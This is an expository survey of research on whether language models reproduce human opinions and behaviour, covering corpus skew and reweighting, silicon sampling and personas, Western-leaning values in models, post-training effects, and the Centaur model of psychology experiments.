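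The best prediction is 75% when the preceding words don't indicate the author's group, 80% when they show that the author belongs to A, and 30% when they show that the author belongs to B. The small amount of text from B does not shift the 30% towards A's figure. Someone who knows that the groups are equally large can therefore average the two group predictions and get the correct 55%, even though the corpus is 90% A.

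Real clues are usually weaker. If a phrase were three times as common in B's texts as in A's, A would still have written three quarters of the texts that contain it, because A writes so much more. The best prediction after that phrase would be 67.5%. A model that has learned the corpus perfectly will therefore treat an ambiguous author mostly as a member of A.

In silicon sampling, researchers ask a model to answer as members of different groups and use the answers in place of a survey, hoping to recover each group's views. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) traces the method to a 2023 proposal to treat models as reflecting the many associations between ideas, attitudes and contexts found among people.

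Surveys offer some support for the idea that a biased dataset can still contain accurate patterns. In *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) re-examined the American Facebook survey. Its median effective sample size was 7 for the overall vaccination rate but 1,999 for the difference in rates between men and women. The survey overestimated vaccination for both sexes, so subtracting one rate from the other cancelled much of the error.

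This doesn't always happen. When Bradley and colleagues used the survey to rank American states by vaccination rate in March 2021, the ranking had a correlation of only 0.31 with the official one, although this rose to 0.78 by May. The toy example also requires more than an accurate difference between the groups, because both groups' figures have to be right for their average to be right.

### What reweighting requires

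Survey statisticians call the last step of the toy example post-stratification. They sort the answers into groups after collecting them, average each group, and weight the averages by the groups' known shares of the population. For example, if too few young people answer a survey, statisticians give extra weight to those who did.

In *Comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"*, Meng (2022) sets out the usual assumptions behind this kind of correction. Inclusion in the data may depend on recorded traits such as age, but among people with the same traits it must not depend on the opinion being measured. Everyone in the population must have some chance of being included. Statisticians also need separate, reliable information about how common the traits are in the population. For a language model, these assumptions mean that each group must be recognisable in text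 and have written enough, and its writers must resemble its non-writers.

It is hard to tell which group a text comes from because authors seldom state who they are. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) point out in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that when a text does name a group, an outsider may well have written it. Suppose that half of the passages describing B's opinion on a question come from members of A and show 10% of B agreeing, while the other half come from members of B and show 30% agreeing. A model prompted with B's name would then reflect the average, 20%, even if B's own writing elsewhere in the corpus reflected the true figure of 30%.

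The amount of text matters more as the groups become narrower. A tenth of a large corpus is plenty for learning about B as a whole, but perhaps not about older rural women in B who left school early. Meng describes the same trade-off in predictions about individuals, where matching a person on more characteristics makes the data more relevant but leaves less of it. For the smallest groups, such as people in Malawi who write in Chichewa, there may be almost no text to learn from. Training also does less to correct errors about rare groups, because those errors add little to the model's total penalty.

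The hardest condition to check is that writers resemble non-writers. Suppose only a tenth of B writes anything, and 30% of those writers agree, compared with 60% of B's non-writers. The true figure for B is then 57%, and the figure for the whole population is 68.5%. Reweighting still gives 55%, which is 13.5 points too low, while the uncorrected corpus figure of 75% is only 6.5 points too high. Reweighting roughly doubles the error in this case, and no one could detect this from the corpus alone because it contains no text from non-writers.

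Surveys have the same problem even with detailed information about their respondents. The US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000 respondents per wave, and the bureau weighted their answers by age, sex, education, race and state. The survey still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points, according to Bradley and colleagues. They suggest that political partisanship may have contributed, since it is related both to vaccination and to answering surveys, and the bureau may not ask about it.

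### Why web text is hard to reweight

Statisticians disagree about how far such corrections can be trusted. In a debate that the International Association of Survey Statisticians published in *The Survey Statistician* (2026), Changbao Wu argues that samples without random selection are an indispensable part of the future of surveys. He calls reliable information about the target population "the most crucial ingredient" in analysing such samples. Li-Chun Zhang replies that no method is guaranteed to correct for selection, and that even a complete list of the population with everyone's characteristics would not solve the problem.

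A web corpus does not meet even Wu's more permissive standard. He distinguishes a non-probability sample from "an arbitrary dataset". The sample must be designed, at least in part, to cover a defined population and to record both the opinions of interest and the traits needed for weighting. Nobody designed the web to do this, and most of its documents include no record of who wrote them.

A model may partly compensate for the lack of labels by using dialect, subject matter and style to distinguish many kinds of author that no developer has named. But post-stratification also requires the size of each group, and no census counts people by how they write. Using census figures therefore means asking the model about census categories, such as women over 60, and the answers then depend on how the corpus uses those labels.

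*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) proposes a check that does not require knowing the true answers. It compares a model's answers about the whole population with its answers about men and women separately, and about narrower groups defined also by race, education and religion. In a real survey, the results for the narrower groups must combine to give the results for the broader ones. In the toy example, a model that answered 80% for A, 30% for B and 75% for everyone would fail, because two equal groups with those figures average 55%. Its answer for "everyone" would describe the corpus instead of the population.

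A model could pass the check and still be wrong about every group in a consistent way. Even correct totals would not be enough for every purpose. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) reports that measures that examine one question at a time can miss a model's failure to reproduce the combinations of answers that real people give.

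## Whose opinions and values do models express?

If models take on the views of the people who write online, their answers should resemble those of people in rich, well-connected countries more than those of people elsewhere. Atari and colleagues tested this in 2023 with the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, and many later studies follow their design. They used survey answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations and put the same questions to one of OpenAI's GPT models, collecting 1,000 answers to each so they could measure the spread as well as the average. After cleaning the data, they had 262 survey variables left.

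For each nation, they correlated the average human answers with GPT's answers across all the variables to score how closely GPT resembled that nation. They then compared the scores with an existing index of cultural distance from the United States, which covers 49 of the nations. The correlation was −.70, so GPT's answers resembled a nation's less the further its culture was from that of the United States. Resemblance also rose with national income per person (.85) and the share of people online (.69). Rich countries tend to be well connected and culturally close to the United States, so these correlations are not enough to determine which of the three matters most.

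GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away.

Atari and colleagues also used two tasks that do not ask about attitudes. In the triad task, a participant sees three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and says which two belong together. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while hair and shampoo are related by use. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair words by category, while people elsewhere tend to pair them by relationship. The researchers queried GPT 1,100 times with 20 triads and compared the results with those of 31 human populations. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

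For the self-concept task, they asked GPT, again 1,100 times, to list ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am...". It mostly produced personal characteristics, as WEIRD people do when they describe themselves. People in other societies more often mention family ties and social roles. This task measures what GPT attributes to the average person, which may differ from how it answers for itself.

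GPT's answers resembled those of WEIRD populations only in part. Atari and colleagues used principal components analysis, which condenses many correlated questions into a few dimensions. On the two largest dimensions, which captured 34.3% of the variation, GPT fell near WEIRD populations. On the third and fourth, it was an outlier among all the populations in the survey. Atari and colleagues named the training data as the most likely cause of the WEIRD skew but did not test this. Doing so would have required comparing models trained on different corpora.

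### Newer models

The skew has persisted in later models. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested twelve models with ten survey questions that political scientists use to place countries on a cultural map. One axis of the map runs from survival to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular values. Tao and colleagues had used the same questions in 2024 and placed five GPT models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In the new study, ten of the twelve models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten fell in the self-expression half.

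The positions of individual models were much less certain. Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much each model's answer to a question varied between repeated runs and between rewordings of the prompt. In 42% of 117 combinations of model and question, the sum of these two figures was larger than the differences between models. Changing the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, a distance comparable to that between countries on the map. The general lean towards the West is therefore fairly well established, but a claim that one company's model is, for example, closer to Dutch values than another's usually is not.

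Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, looked at each letter of the acronym separately. They ranked countries by how closely their survey answers matched a model's, and ranked them again by schooling, industrial performance, income and political rights, and by whether they counted as Western. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. They also had three language models judge whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and counted a violation if at least two agreed. The table gives some of the results:

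| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with being Western | .28 | .25 | .23 | .11 | .14 |
| Correlation with political rights | .42 | .40 | .38 | .30 | .30 |
| Answers judged to violate a human right | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 15.6% | 14.0% |

BLOOM, whose corpus covers 46 languages, was the least WEIRD overall. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. Their figures support this only for the comparison with GPT-4. Qwen's rate was lower than Llama-3's and almost the same as that of GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model. Three of the five models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, were also the judges, so they helped to grade their own answers. However, the verdicts matched human ones in 91% of a sample of 150.

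Even if the statistical link is weak, the conflict that worries Zhou and colleagues is real. A model that reproduced world opinion faithfully would sometimes express views its developers have good reasons not to promote. In the survey, 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan said it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife. GPT-3.5 also answered "never". Showing that a model is unrepresentative therefore does not settle whether it should change.

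The lean also appears when people ask for advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) presented ten personal dilemmas to Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini for users in ten countries, and scored 840 responses against the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was more individualist than the values people in those countries reported. The gap was largest in Nigeria, at 1.85 points against an average of 0.76. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the survey answers. The paper attributes this to stereotypes of traditional Japan that no longer match what Japanese people say, a different error from treating everyone as an American.

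### Models made in China

Models from Chinese companies offer a partial test of the role of the training corpus. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people from both countries. The comparison used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about matters such as care, loyalty and purity, and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. Each model answered 20 times in each condition. The researchers standardised the ratings to remove any general tendency to choose high numbers, then measured how similar each model's pattern of answers was to each participant's.

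The models were more similar to the Americans on both questionnaires. On the World Values Survey questions, average similarity was .30 lower to Chinese participants than to American participants, on a scale from −1 to 1. This gap was only .03 smaller for Chinese models. Asking in Chinese or telling the model it was a Chinese national also had small effects. Five models refused to answer some questions, such as the one about abortion, so the main survey analysis excluded them.

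A few topics contributed most to the difference. Like the Americans, the models gave very high ratings to statements about caring for others, while the Chinese participants gave them average ratings. The models and the Americans were also more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex, and less accepting of corporal punishment, than the Chinese participants.

Haslett and colleagues found that all 20 models' answers to the moral questionnaire were more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. This is less distinctive than it sounds, because even the Chinese participants' average answers tilted slightly toward Americans, but the tilt was substantially larger for every model.

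*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scored models on the cultural dimensions of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as how readily people accept unequal power, and prompted each model in its "native" language. Alibaba's Qwen closely matched Chinese values on every dimension, while DeepSeek resembled the American models on some of them. Haslett and colleagues, by contrast, had found both of the Qwen models they tested closer to Americans. The choice of questions therefore seems to affect the result at least as much as the choice of model.

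Neither study shows which opinions a model trained mainly on Chinese text would express, because the companies do not disclose their training data. A Chinese company that needs trillions of words may well use more English than Chinese, since Common Crawl has over seven times as many pages in English. OpenAI has also alleged that DeepSeek trained on the output of GPT models, which would pass on some of their opinions.

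### Asking a model to answer as someone else

The skew would matter less for social research if a prompt could correct it. Persona prompting tells a model to answer as a particular kind of person. Argyle, Busby and colleagues argued for it in *Out of One, Many* (2023), which introduced the term "silicon sampling". They accepted that GPT-3's direct answers would reflect the bias of its training data, so they wrote first-person backstories for real participants in the American National Election Studies, with details such as race, age, gender, ideology and party. GPT-3 then continued each backstory by choosing a presidential candidate or listing words to describe a political group.

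Within groups defined by traits such as race or party, the proportions and correlations in the model's answers were similar to those in human answers. Argyle and colleagues called this property algorithmic fidelity. It would let a suitable prompt bring out each group's views even though the corpus is skewed.

Other early results were encouraging. Von der Heyde and colleagues created personas for 1,905 respondents to a German election study, using 13 characteristics for each. According to *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, GPT-3.5 predicted their votes better than chance, though this is easy to do because anyone who knows a person's party and ideology can usually guess their vote. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that Tao and colleagues used national personas to bring GPT models closer to local values in over 70% of countries, but did not eliminate the bias.

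Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues found in 2024 that the average opinions of silicon samples could resemble those in the American National Election Studies, but the answers varied less than those of real respondents. The estimated relationships between people's characteristics and their opinions also often differed markedly from those for real respondents, and some changed direction. A researcher using such a sample to study whether education makes people more or less favourable to a policy could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

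Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, compared silicon samples with very small human ones. They prompted six models with personas from Argentina, China, the United Kingdom and the United States, using Spanish and Mandarin where appropriate, and asked about living standards, economic policy and democracy. They then drew people at random from the World Values Survey and checked whether the human or the synthetic average was closer to the true one:

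| People drawn | How often the human average was closer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% |
| 2 | 60.8% |
| 16 | more than 86% |
| 128 | 97.6% |

By this measure, a silicon sample of any size was about as useful as one or two randomly chosen people. As with the 2.3 million election answers, collecting more answers would not help, because the error comes from the model.

### Too little disagreement

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* examined how much synthetic respondents disagree. "Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose opinions people adopt without reflection. The researchers asked GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 3.1 the same questions about abortion and illegal immigration that Americans had answered in a 2020 survey. The models answered as 395 personas, one for each combination of sex, race, education and religion in the survey.

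In 40% of the groups, more than 95% of the real respondents chose the same answer on abortion. For GPT-4 and the largest Llama model, the figure was 80%. On immigration, it was 30% for people and close to 100% for GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models. The survey had only about 16 respondents per group, and a group with one member is unanimous by definition, so the human figures probably overstate agreement within groups and understate the gap between people and models.

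The personas also failed the consistency check described earlier, which requires results for narrow groups to add up to those for broad ones. When the researchers specified nothing, or only sex, race and education, GPT-4 most often answered that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When they added religion, the most common answer became that abortion should be legal only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. About half of the real respondents chose the first answer and 23% chose the second. One would expect this shift if the model relied on a stereotype of religious people.

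One possible explanation for such stereotypes is that, as Wang and colleagues point out, outsiders write much of the text that names a group. Another is that writers tend to use a label like "Catholic" when religion is relevant, so the label may suggest a more devout person than the average Catholic. None of these studies tests either explanation.

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) gave Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, personas for ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They then compared its answers to 193 questions with responses from the World Values Survey. The personas made the average answers more accurate for nine of the ten groups but reduced their variety, often to a single answer.

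They also checked which opinions go together across groups, for example whether groups that value family also respect authority. The pattern in the model's answers correlated only .16 with the human pattern. Two random halves of the survey correlated at .999, so noise in the human data cannot explain the difference. A larger model might do better.

### Machine bias

In *Machine bias* (2025), Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues found that personas' errors favoured different groups depending on the model and the topic. They therefore rejected the idea that personas are consistently more accurate for the groups that write most, which one might expect if the corpus alone caused the errors.

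da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, reproduced the study and extended it to newer models. The design sorts World Values Survey respondents from five countries into as many as 687 groups by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. A model receives an interview-style description of each group and answers questions about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust.

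The reproduction helps to explain why the errors look arbitrary. On happiness, the typical difference between two groups was only 29% as large in the answers of Mixtral, one of the original models, as in the survey. If a model describes nearly everyone as fairly happy, it will be accurate for the groups that are fairly happy. On religious attendance, its usual answer may be close to the answers of quite different groups. Each group's error then depends mostly on how far its survey answers are from the model's usual answer.

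This is compatible with the finding that models lean towards WEIRD countries, because a model can lean in one direction overall while its errors on single questions vary. Atari and colleagues averaged over 262 variables, while the machine bias studies examine four questions one at a time. The prompts also differ, since Atari and colleagues did not give GPT a national persona.

da Silva and colleagues separate three things that a good silicon sample has to get right:

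- **Accuracy** is how close the model's answers for each group are to that group's real answers. It equals 1 minus the average distance between the two, where the distance is the share of the scale that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- **Adaptability** is whether the model's groups differ from one another as much as the real groups do.
- **Structure** is whether the right groups differ. It is the rank correlation between the distances separating each pair of groups in the model and in the survey.

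They tested six open models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the older Mixtral, some of them in several versions and with two ways of extracting answers. Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median accuracy was .83, which on a four-option question means misplacing the average answer by about half a step. The median structure was .06, or almost no relationship.

An accuracy of .83 is lower than what a method that ignores the personas and predicts the overall survey average for every group achieves. That method scored between .85 and .92, and did at least as well as the model in 157 of the 164 cases. Making the groups more distinct did not solve the problem. Among 52 results for newer models without extra training, nine showed larger differences between groups than the survey, but only one of the nine had a structure score above .1, because the models were exaggerating differences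 between the wrong groups.

Da Silva and colleagues further trained the open models on Mexican answers to other World Values Survey questions. This moved the models' average answers closer to those of Mexicans, but did not improve how well the models represented differences among Mexicans. Similar training on German answers did not improve how well they represented Germans.

### Asking for percentages instead

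Part of the difficulty comes from asking a model to play one person at a time. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared two ways of questioning GPT-4o-mini. The model either answered 20 times as a member of a group, such as liberal white women, or estimated what percentage of the group would choose each option. The 84 policy questions and 20 groups came from a survey of about 60,000 Americans.

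The direct estimates were closer to the real distribution in 77% of cases. Their spread was about right, while the simulated individuals agreed with one another far too much. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the survey came out before the model's training period ended, so the training data may have included summaries of the results. If that does not explain the advantage, the model has usable information about disagreement within a group that is missing from its answers when it plays the group's members.

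In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) found the same gap in three open models. They asked each model to estimate what percentage of a group would choose each option, and separately recorded the probabilities it assigned to the options when answering as a member of that group. The two methods gave different most likely answers on 37% of World Values Survey questions. A model that estimates a population's opinions well may therefore not express those opinions in conversation.

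Liu and colleagues also found a flaw in ordinary similarity scores. When they asked one model, OLMo, for percentages without naming a country, Mongolia was the second-closest match among the 66 countries and regions in the survey, although OLMo's corpus contains almost no Mongolian text. Both Mongolians' answers and OLMo's percentages were spread almost evenly across the options. Studies that rank countries by similarity to a model may therefore partly be ranking them by how divided their people are.

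### The corpus or post-training?

Some of the skew probably comes from post-training. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' opinions with those of 60 American demographic groups. According to Williams and colleagues, the study found that the opinions of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models were closer to those of people demographically similar to the workers who rated the models' answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that raters from WEIRD societies build their own assumptions into the reward signal, but it does not test this in isolation.

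The goals of post-training could have a similar effect whoever the raters are. Haslett and colleagues point out that developers train models to be harmless, and that avoiding harm is close to what the Moral Foundations Questionnaire calls care. Chinese companies that use the same methods would produce models that respond to the statements about care like Americans, even with a different corpus. This is speculation, but it fits the finding that, of the questionnaire's six subjects, only care helped explain why the models were closer to Americans.

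Post-training is also a likely cause of the narrowed variety. The "Das Man" paper attributes the narrowing to optimising models for accuracy. Suppose 60% of a group holds one opinion and 40% another. Guessing members' opinions in those proportions will be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while always guessing the majority opinion will be right 60% of the time. A system rewarded only for correct guesses should therefore always give the majority answer.

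However, pretraining does not reward guesses this way. As the previous section showed, its penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, here 60% and 40%. The argument applies better to post-training, where a model can get more reward by reliably giving the answer most raters prefer. In line with this, Williams and colleagues cite research showing that the lack of diversity is a particular problem in instruction-tuned models.

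Evidence that the training corpus shapes the values models express is mostly indirect. BLOOM's low WEIRD scores fit its multilingual corpus, but the five models in that comparison also differ in age, size and post-training. According to *Measuring the Machine*, the 2024 paper *Investigating cultural alignment of LLMs* surveyed models in Arabic and English and found that they matched a culture better when questioned in its main language and when their pretraining was suited to that culture. The effect of language is inconsistent in newer models. In the study of personal dilemmas, using the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, and made no difference to GPT-5.4's.

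Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that training data explains the Western lean. They cite AceGPT, a model adapted to Arabic, which refused so many questions that they could not place it on the map. When they filled in one missing answer with the scale's midpoint, the model landed near East Asian and Eastern European countries but not near any Arab country. This is weak evidence against the corpus explanation, because all their questions were in English and the model's developers added the Arabic text after its original pretraining.

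The most direct evidence that a model's opinions depend on who wrote its training text comes from OpinionGPT, which Williams and colleagues compared with persona prompting. Its developers trained a separate add-on to one model, Phi-3, for each of ten groups, using Reddit posts by members of that group, so the add-ons differed only in whose writing they had learned from. For every group, Phi-3 matched the group's survey answers more closely with the add-on than without it. Some of this improvement may come only from the answers being more varied, often more so than real people's. The add-ons also did even worse than personas at reproducing which opinions go together.

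## Do models respond like people in psychology experiments?

Unlike surveys, which collect people's opinions, experiments record what people do in a situation that a researcher has set up. A participant might choose between two gambles, decide whether a string of letters is a word, or rate how wrong an action is. Psychologists have found many regularities in these responses, including systematic mistakes. A model could express unrepresentative political opinions and still make the same reasoning errors as most people.

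### Repeating famous experiments with GPT-3.5

An early test used studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments to see whether their findings held up. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) gave 14 of the project's 28 studies to GPT-3.5, running each about 1,000 times and treating every run as a participant. They left out the other 14 because those relied on pictures, national comparisons or other features that did not suit a text-only model.

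Park and colleagues could analyse only eight of these 14 studies. GPT-3.5 reproduced three of the eight original findings, while the people in Many Labs 2 had reproduced four. In the other six studies, nearly every run gave the same answer to a central question, which left too little variation to analyse. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of taste or morality as if they had one right answer. When asked about its politics in one of these six studies, GPT-3.5 identified as conservative in 99.6% of runs, but as liberal in 99.3% when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

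Even where GPT-3.5 reproduced a finding, the effect could be far larger than in people. Psychologists often measure effect size with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In one of the studies, people judge the giver of an expensive scarf to be more generous than the giver of a cheap coat, even if the coat cost more. The effect was 0.69 in the original experiment, 0.78 in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 in GPT-3.5. Cohen's d can become this large when answers hardly vary, because the difference is then divided by a tiny standard deviation.

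In another study, people thought a teacher was slightly more likely to call on them if they had not prepared for class (d = 0.18 in Many Labs 2). GPT-3.5 showed a much larger effect in the opposite direction (d = −2.49). The model is long out of date, but answers that vary too little and effects that are too large also appear in tests of much newer models.

### Scoring every human response

Counting reproduced findings is a coarse way to compare models with people, because two groups can show the same average effect while their members behave quite differently. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, instead measured how well models predict each participant's individual responses. They invited researchers to contribute data from their experiments. The resulting collection, Psych-201, contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021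 people in hundreds of experiments on learning from rewards, risky choices, memory, reasoning, moral judgement, language and other subjects.

Each entry is a written transcript of one participant's session. In one experiment, participants press E if a compound word exists in English and R if it does not. The participant whose transcript appears in the paper wrongly rejected "seaplane". A good model of people has to allow for such mistakes rather than always predict the right answer.

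The model receives the transcript up to a given response and assigns a probability, p, to what the participant did next. The score for that response is −log p, the same penalty as in pretraining, so lower is better. Suppose a participant responds three times, and two models assign these probabilities to what the participant actually did:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average score |
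|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 40% | 70% | 0.50 |
| Model B | 95% | 5% | 95% | 1.03 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |

Both models give the participant's actual choice the higher probability on the first and third responses, but not on the second. Model B still scores worse than a coin toss because it gives the wrong choice on the second response a probability close to 1. The score therefore favours models that assign less extreme probabilities when people's choices are hard to predict.

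### The effect of post-training

Binz and colleagues applied this measure to three families of models whose developers publish both the base model and its post-trained versions: Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo. The base model predicted people better than its post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average disadvantage (Cohen's d) was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 for those trained to process images.

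These effects are small. If two models' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random response from the post-trained model scored worse than one from the other model 53% of the time, compared with 50% for two equally good models. Binz and colleagues therefore have strong evidence that post-training lowers behavioural similarity to people, but not that it makes a human-like model behave nothing like a person.

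The gap has grown over successive generations of Qwen. For instruction-tuned models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Part of this growth may come from the base models, which became better at predicting people over the same period, so a newer assistant is not necessarily less human-like than an older one.

One possible explanation is that post-training only makes models more certain, as with model B in the example. In that case, a post-trained model would still favour the same responses as its base model, so it would predict people's choices correctly just as often. In experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted correctly less often than their base models. Excess certainty may contribute to the gap, but it cannot account for all of it.

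The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that models learn human reasoning shortcuts and biases during pretraining, and that developers then train these away by rewarding correct answers. This explanation fits the pattern, but they did not test it by varying the rewards. A model that has learned to avoid a common human fallacy is a less accurate stand-in for people, even though it is more useful as an assistant.

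Describing the participant to the model barely helped. Before each transcript, the researchers added an interview that gave the person's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available. The effect of this information ranged from −0.02 to 0.02. It was no more useful in experiments on development, where behaviour does vary with age. The personas in the previous section sometimes improved the average answers of a group, but a group's average is a poor predictor of what one member will do next. The transcripts also contain the person's earlier responses, which may be more useful to the model than a description.

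Base models have not become more human-like in every respect. People slow down at unexpected words when they read, and psychologists have used the probabilities from language models to predict these delays. Until about 2022, models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting reading times. Since then the relationship has reversed, according to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025).

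Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal largely to memory. A model easily predicts the last word of "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo", but many readers never learned this fact or have forgotten it. An English-speaking child hears or reads at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 learned from up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. A model can also retrieve a name from many pages earlier, and its memory doesn't fade as a person's does. More capable base models may therefore predict people's choices better while diverging further from how people read.

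### Training a model on experiments

If training for correct answers makes a model less like people, training on people's actual responses might make it more like them. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They created a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. They used Psych-101 (the predecessor of Psych-201), which contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. They left Llama's 70 billion original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, equal to 0.15% of that number.

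The researchers compared Centaur with the original Llama and with specialised cognitive models, which are sets of equations that psychologists have designed to describe behaviour in one type of task. Lower scores are better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
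| A choice of three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The new story had magic carpets instead of the spaceships in the training data. Centaur had trained on choices between two slot machines and between more than three, but never exactly three. Its training data contained no logical reasoning.

In the first row, Llama typically gave a probability of about 56% to what a participant did, and Centaur gave 64%. This gain is a d of 0.20. The losses from ordinary post-training, at 0.07 to 0.14, are about 35% to 70% as large. Binz and colleagues later tested Centaur on the Psych-201 tasks that were new to it and found that fine-tuning had raised behavioural similarity by an average of 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. Post-training can therefore make a model more human-like if it rewards human behaviour.

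The margin over the cognitive models is harder to interpret. Psychologists usually fit these models to each participant and then predict that person's later choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the models are at a disadvantage when they have to predict the choices of people they weren't fitted to.

### Predicting the next choice and behaving like a person

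Namazova and colleagues also argue that a model can predict people well without being able to behave like them. Suppose a participant chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The left machine pays out more often for the first 50 choices, and the right one does after that. The participant chooses left 54 times, notices the change, and chooses right the remaining 46 times. The rule "same choice as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule were used to play the game, it would choose the same machine every time.

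Researchers who want to replace participants with a model need one that can play the whole game, with its own choices determining what happens next. Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur this way on a game like the one above. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it adapted less clearly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. This evidence is weaker than it first appears because the comparison data for this game came from a simple learning equation rather than from people.

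The other two tasks used human data. In one, participants chose between two slot machines with either one or six choices left. People with six choices left explore the less familiar machine more, since they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur did not show this effect, although the task was in its training data. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, participants must work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur had not trained on this test and made many more errors than people.

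Binz and colleagues had reported that in their own simulations of the slot machine task, Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored in a similar way. They measured total earnings and estimated how much each simulated player valued information, while Namazova and colleagues tracked the share of good choices from trial to trial. Centaur can evidently match people on overall measures of the game without matching how their choices change as they play.

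Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, accept that Centaur predicts responses better than existing models in 159 of 160 experiments, and they regard Psych-101 as a valuable resource. They object to the suggestion that Centaur contributes to a unified theory of the mind, for three reasons:

- Nobody had tested it severely, by checking whether it reproduces the particular effects that psychologists use to decide between theories.
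- It has none of the basic limits of human cognition, so it behaves implausibly when researchers make simple changes to an experiment or give it absurd instructions.
- Even if it behaved like a person in these cases, it would not explain why people behave as they do.

The experiments by Namazova and colleagues support the first criticism, because their second task is designed to detect results like the effect of having more choices left. The third criticism would apply to any model that only predicts, however accurate.

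### Smaller successors and a broader one

Other critics suspected that Centaur was relying on patterns in the sequence of choices, such as people's tendency to repeat themselves, and ignoring the task. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, examined this in smaller models of the same kind. They fine-tuned 14 models on Psych-101, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, and removed parts of the transcripts from 27 experiments. They then calculated how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none:

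| What the transcript contained | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Placeholders instead of stimuli and feedback | −0.12 |
| Only the earlier choices | −0.26 |

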